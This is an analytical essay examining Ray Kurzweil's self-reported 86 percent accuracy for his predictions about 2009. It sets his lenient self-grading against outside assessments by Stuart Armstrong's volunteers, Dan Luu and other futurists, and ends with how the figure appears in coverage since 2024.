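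Kurzweil graded his prediction about translating telephones "essentially correct". He had predicted that people would commonly use them "for many language pairs" and that translation would be "a routine capability" of a personal computer. He acknowledges that none were on sale as of June 2009. That October an iPhone app called Jibbigo began translating speech between Spanish and English, and Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic versions followed in 2010. He defends "commonly used" by pointing to the app's popularity and noting that he had not written "ubiquitous".

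He hardly defends "routine capability". His main evidence is that IBM had delivered translation software for laptops to the American military in 2006, which shows that a computer could translate but not that computers routinely did. Elsewhere in the report, he relies on the same app to mark a nearly identical prediction as fully correct. That prediction was that hearing people would commonly use machines to translate speech.

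Kurzweil is just as lenient on some predictions that his critics did not dispute. He had predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images. He marks this correct, though he admits that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. One of his examples is Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010, and by his own rule a product from 2010 can support only "essentially correct". Skype is a better example, since its users were already making free video calls from their computers.

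Kurzweil also marks as correct his prediction that at least half of all transactions would take place online, relying mainly on electronic trading in currencies and securities. The prediction may well be true by value, but he gives no figure to support it if "transactions" means people buying things.

"Partially correct" is also sometimes generous. Kurzweil predicted that engineers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built molecule by molecule, with their own computational controls. In the discussion he describes progress in placing atoms precisely and in making very small circuits, but he names no such machine. The grade does not raise his 86 percent, which excludes partial successes, but it helps keep the number of wrong predictions down to three.

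Reducing all four disputed grades to "partially correct" would lower Kurzweil's score from 86.4 to 83.7 percent. A grader would have to reject 54 of his 127 successes to bring it below 50 percent. The four came under scrutiny because critics already doubted them, so assuming that the rest are equally weak would be the selection bias that Kurzweil complained about.

### Where Kurzweil was right or strict

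Critics sometimes judged predictions by stronger claims than Kurzweil had made. He reports that one critic said his forecast of displays that project images onto the eyes was false. But the chapter says only that such displays "are also used", and the U.S. Army's Stryker Brigade had been using them for several years. That sentence deserves the grade "correct", though it was a safe prediction.

Kurzweil marked his prediction about self-driving cars wrong, explaining in his reply to Forbes that the technology was still experimental. He could have claimed partial credit based on Google's test drives and a 2007 competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, in which robot cars completed an urban course while obeying traffic laws. He gave other predictions partial credit on weaker evidence.

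The prediction about a trillion-dollar company is a better test, because a literal reading would have helped Kurzweil. He joked about PetroChina but did not take credit, since he had not meant companies outside the United States. He judged this prediction by what he had intended, though he had relied on the exact words for the eyeglass displays. His most consistent critic could fairly ask him to choose one method, but he did not always choose the one that raised his score.

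He was also frank about some technologies he had ties to. He had sat on the board of NeuroSonics, a company developing music generated from brain waves, and had predicted that such music would be a popular genre. He disclosed the connection and said that the technology never reached the market and that the company was inactive. He still graded the prediction "partially correct", which is more generous than his own account supports.

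In his reply to Forbes, Kurzweil introduces "a detailed and carefully researched 148 page report", gives its percentages and refers to predictions "considered 'wrong' in this report", as if someone else had graded them. He writes "I rated this prediction as wrong" only after that, so a reader who stopped at the percentages could have taken them for an independent assessment. This helps explain why The New Atlantis complained that he had not named himself as the report's author.

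## What would show who was right

### A dozen predictions out of 147

Kurzweil's complaint that Anissimov had singled out seven predictions also applies to Newsweek's sidebar and to Knapp's 12. By Kurzweil's own count, 20 of the 147 predictions were not successes, so a critic could pick 12 failures from those without contradicting his 86 percent success rate.

A small random sample can still test a large claim. If Kurzweil's figures are right, a random sample of 12 predictions should contain one or two misses, and most of the 12 would be misses in about one sample in 6,000. Knapp's headline was "Mostly Inaccurate", so he must have picked weak predictions, graded more severely than Kurzweil, or both. He did grade some predictions more severely, including the forecast of economic expansion.

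Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) with a random sample of ten predictions. He judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. The sample is small, but if 86 percent of the predictions had met Armstrong's standard, a random ten would include five or fewer successes less than once in a hundred draws.

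Grading every prediction avoids biased sampling, but whoever divides the prose into items still influences the score. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the prediction about intelligent roads false but had to mark the next statement, about conventional local roads, true. The volunteer complained in the comments that it was only trivially true. The passage scores 50 percent when split in two, but would be a miss if graded as one prediction. Another commenter defended the split because "A, though B" asserts both A and B. That is logically correct, but the split gives the safe half of the sentence as much weight as the bold half.

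Repeating one idea in several forms has a similar effect. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a forecaster can predict faster chips for laptops, then for supercomputers, and count one trend as two successes.

### What anyone could have guessed

Aaron Saenz, who reviewed Kurzweil's report in 2011, pointed to easy items on the list and argued that a hit rate means little without knowing what others would have guessed. The missing baseline is the score an ordinary informed person would have reached on the same predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan's betting record shows why it matters. In a 2022 blog post comparing forecasters, the programmer Dan Luu notes that Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. That takes good judgment, but people learn little from it about how the world will change.

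Brian Wang used the same point to defend Kurzweil. Replying to Rennie, he argued that a scorer has to weigh how difficult each prediction was, and that IEEE Spectrum's own technology picks were no clearer than Kurzweil's predictions. The first argument is good. The second may embarrass the magazine, but it does not make Kurzweil's wording more precise.

Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance. When a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he conceded that it was a subjective impression and that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for a proper base rate. Another reader suggested asking non-experts to say in advance which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then comparing scores ten years later. One commenter had accidentally done something similar by noting agreement or disagreement in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high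 school. Such a baseline would still be a little unfair to Kurzweil, because it is easier to agree with an idea than to think of it.

Guessing afterwards what people would have said is even less reliable. Two commenters argued over whether China's economic rise was obvious in 1999. One thought it was, because China already had the world's seventh-largest economy and was growing faster than the six above it. The other replied that people had once been just as sure about Japan, and invited him to bet on Chinese growth over the next decade, but he declined to bet on an exact rate.

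Kurzweil looks good next to one contemporary forecast, though a psychic's predictions are a low standard for comparison. In 1998 Joseph McMoneagle, who says he can perceive distant events by "remote viewing", published a book of dated predictions, which a reader of a second *Assessing Kurzweil* post proposed as a control group. McMoneagle expected the average computer of 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, but new machines that year commonly had a gigabyte or more. Anyone who took exponential growth seriously would have guessed far higher.

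Comparing Kurzweil with other professional futurists is a harder test. Andy Hines graded forecasts about 2025 that he and his colleagues had made in the 1990s, and found 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. Together these make 88 percent, slightly more than the 86 percent Kurzweil gets by adding the same two grades, although Hines described his own results as not quite as good as Kurzweil's. According to Hines, Ed Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, reported 67 percent for forecasts going back to the late 1960s. Futurists may typically get scores like these when they grade their own forecasts.

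The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, also grades its own forecasts, but it tries to word them so that they can be proved wrong. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits, on forecasts that looked only a year ahead. Unless those forecasts were much bolder than Kurzweil's, his higher score over a decade is probably due in large part to looser wording, easier predictions or more lenient grading.

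Lenient grading alone can account for a large difference in scores. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge about 50 percent on nine predictions from 2004, taking them as written. He estimated that they would score between 78 and 89 percent if he gave credit for being roughly right, as people often do when grading futurists.

### Scores from outside graders

After his sample of ten predictions, Armstrong organized a larger assessment. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted ratings. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, rated all 172, and another rated ten. Together the nine made 531 ratings,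 about three for each statement.

Armstrong told assessors to count a prediction as correct if it had come true in the United States by 2011, almost the same allowance that Kurzweil gave himself. They had to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. A prediction also had to be one that somebody in 1999 could have used to make a profit. Trivial predictions still counted, so "Computers will get faster" would have been a success.

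The volunteers rated 27 percent of the statements true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false. They could not decide on the remaining 11 percent. (These are shares of all ratings, so statements that several people rated count more than once.) A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated 30 percent true or weakly true, 12 points lower than the first group, and 57 percent false or weakly false. Its members could choose which statements to rate, which makes their result less rigorous, but they covered all but one of the 172, so a biased choice of predictions is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups had nearly the same instructions but interpreted the same statements differently.

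| Grader | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | True by 2009 or within about two years | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| The same volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True by 2011 | 27% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | Every part true | 7% |

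Most of the gap between 86 and 42 percent must come from how people read the predictions and what they knew about the technology of 2009. The volunteers did not differ enough from one another to explain it. Lateness does not explain it either, because both sides allowed about two years. Nor does the finer division of the text, which should have helped Kurzweil if it produced more easy items.

On the second of these, Kurzweil has a possible defense. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that the volunteers may not have known about the newest products, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether they changed their minds. A volunteer who had never heard of the Army's eyepiece displays might well have marked that prediction false. Only about a quarter of the ratings came with comments or reasons, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. But the volunteers would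 have to have made a very large number of such mistakes to explain the gap between their 42 percent and Kurzweil's 86.

Luu's 7 percent covers a largely different set of predictions from Kurzweil's 147. Luu was checking a claim by Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil and had cited a Wikipedia list in support of the 86 percent. Luu graded that list, which runs from 1985 to 2019, and found four of 59 predictions right, or seven of 62 on a looser count. Only 15 entries are for 2009, and many of the others are for 2019, which Kurzweil's 147 do not cover. Wikipedia's editors had also chosen and paraphrased the entries, and they had little reason to include unremarkable predictions, such as that teachers would still stand in front of classes.

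Luu says that he graded predictions as written, so an "and" requires every part to be true. He failed the entry about computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books because he thought only the books had come true. But he did not always keep to the wording. The entry on eyeglass displays says only that people use them, and he marked it wrong because pilots were already using such displays in 1999, which made it "nonsensical" to count limited uses as a success. That is a sensible standard for a forecast, but it puts the spirit of the prediction above the letter, to Kurzweil's disadvantage. Rennie had caught Kurzweil switching between the two in his own favor.

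Luu also argued that adding up everybody's ratings is meaningless when some people rate far more statements than others and skip whichever they like. The uneven number of ratings is a fair concern, since one volunteer supplied nearly a third of the 531. But Armstrong also averaged the results person by person, and the totals changed by only about one point. He found only three ratings out of order, so skipping was rare too.

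Luu's criticism has more force against a 2020 follow-up, in which 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022), a reply on LessWrong, reworked those data and found between three and 14 "true" predictions, depending on how one combines the votes. The reply also objects to Luu's view that anything short of "true" is false. Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) had been more generous, comparing all the true and weakly true ratings with all the false and weakly false ones. In a passage that Luu quotes, Karnofsky places Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine".

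### Could the predictions fail?

The volunteers' ratings also test Rennie's charge in IEEE Spectrum that most of the predictions border on the unfalsifiable. If no outcome could count against the predictions, the volunteers should have struggled to rate them. But only 11 percent of their ratings were undecided, and about 60 percent were plainly true or plainly false. Even if every undecided rating had been in Kurzweil's favor, his score would have risen only to 54 percent.

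Armstrong had told the raters to settle unclear terms for themselves, though, which lowered the share of undecided ratings. Adding the "weakly" ratings to the undecided ones gives 40 percent, a large minority, which is probably a better measure of how much of the wording caused trouble.

Assessors can also each be confident and still disagree with one another. One reader's first impression of the 2009 data was that the two sets of Youtopia ratings agreed fairly well where they overlapped, and that Armstrong's nine volunteers agreed less. In the 2019 exercise, the most common rating for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many people marked it false or weakly false. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* attributes this disagreement mainly to different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. If Rennie meant that outsiders could not reject the predictions, he was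 wrong, because they rejected almost half. He was closer to right about how much room the wording left for Kurzweil to accept them.

### Late or wrong

Several of the best-known missed predictions have since more or less come true. IBM's Sequoia went into service in 2012 with a theoretical peak of 20 petaflops, though it sustained only about 16 on the standard test. China's Tianhe-2 exceeded 20 petaflops on the same test in 2013. Microsoft, the company Kurzweil had in mind, reached a market value of a trillion dollars in 2019. Google's self-driving project, by then a sister company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was carrying passengers in several American cities, though without the predicted highways with built-in sensors.

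It is harder to say when live speech translation arrived, because it improved gradually. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation only within the previous few years. In 2022, Luu still called the translations "comically bad", though good enough to help a tourist get around. By late 2025, Apple's earphones could translate live conversation in a few languages.

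The supercomputer took 14 or 15 years instead of the 11 Kurzweil predicted, and the trillion-dollar company and the driverless taxis took more than 20. He was much closer on computing power than on what companies and customers would do with it.

The 2019 predictions also suggest that Kurzweil's errors grow the further ahead he looks, as they would if he expected change to come about twice as fast as it does. The volunteers rated only about a quarter of them true or weakly true, a lower score than for 2009, and about half plainly false. If he were always a few years early, his forecasts for 20 years ahead should do no worse than those for ten. But the 2019 chapter also makes bolder predictions, such as fully convincing virtual touch, so distance may not be the only reason for the lower score.

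Whether a ten-year delay matters depends on what someone wanted the forecast for. Armstrong's rule about making a profit in 1999 is close to Rennie's warning to businesses that rely on the dates. A company founded in 1999 to sell translating telephones in 2009 would have needed to survive perhaps another decade, and most companies could not have raised the money. For someone choosing a career or thinking about public policy, Kurzweil's predictions were useful even with the wrong dates, because they showed in 1999 that such machines were coming at all.

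Luu partly accepts this argument, agreeing that a forecaster whose bold predictions all came true ten years late would have useful insights, even after losing every bet. But he thinks the argument fails for Kurzweil because the predictions he marked right were mostly "boring", such as that the world economy would not collapse. His objection is persuasive for the Wikipedia list but less so for driverless taxis, which were a bold idea in 1999.

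Some of Kurzweil's forecasts keep moving to later dates, so calling them "late" is too generous. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029, so the date had slipped 18 years in the 15 years since. By contrast, his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has kept the same date since 1999.

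The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes such errors easier to see by predicting that something will happen "by" a given year or "no earlier than" it, and later marking the date accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Most of the disputed predictions that eventually came true would be "too optimistic" on that scale, which is more informative than Newsweek's "false" or Kurzweil's "essentially correct".

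### The 86 percent since 2024

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, when chatbots had made his forecasts about artificial intelligence look much less eccentric. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* (2024) criticizes his politics at length but says that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". That is fair to say of his forecast for the $1,000 computer, but too generous to his forecast for the supercomputer. The review doesn't mention the 86 percent figure or the critics who disputed it. It also reverses the dates of his most famous success, a computer chess victory that he predicted for 1998 and that came in 1997, so readers would think it came later than he predicted.

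Other coverage relies on his reputation. A 2025 Cato Institute review admits that the merger of humans and machines "sounds wild", then points to his résumé. Xataka On's *An Expert Predicted the Arrival of the iPhone Years in Advance* (2024) credits him with predicting a specific product, though he had forecast portable wireless computers in general. John Hawkins was less impressed, writing in his Morning Star review, *The many and the singularity*, that the new book "seems to gloat about how right he was".

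Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* credits Kurzweil with 147 "quantifiable predictions" and a claimed accuracy of more than 85 percent, and contrasts them with "vague speculation", although few of the 147 contain a number. The article acknowledges that critics find his forecasts too optimistic, but it does not mention that outsiders had graded them and reached about half his score.

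The figure is most prominent in promotional writing. Diamandis (2026), in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, puts "86% Accuracy" in the headline of a newsletter. The newsletter offers a ticket to an event with Kurzweil to anyone who buys 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. Diamandis says that Kurzweil published the report, but he describes the 147 predictions as made "since the 1990s", as if they covered Kurzweil's whole career. He also says Kurzweil has been right about when things would happen, and he counts self-driving cars among the successes, although Kurzweil had marked that prediction wrong.
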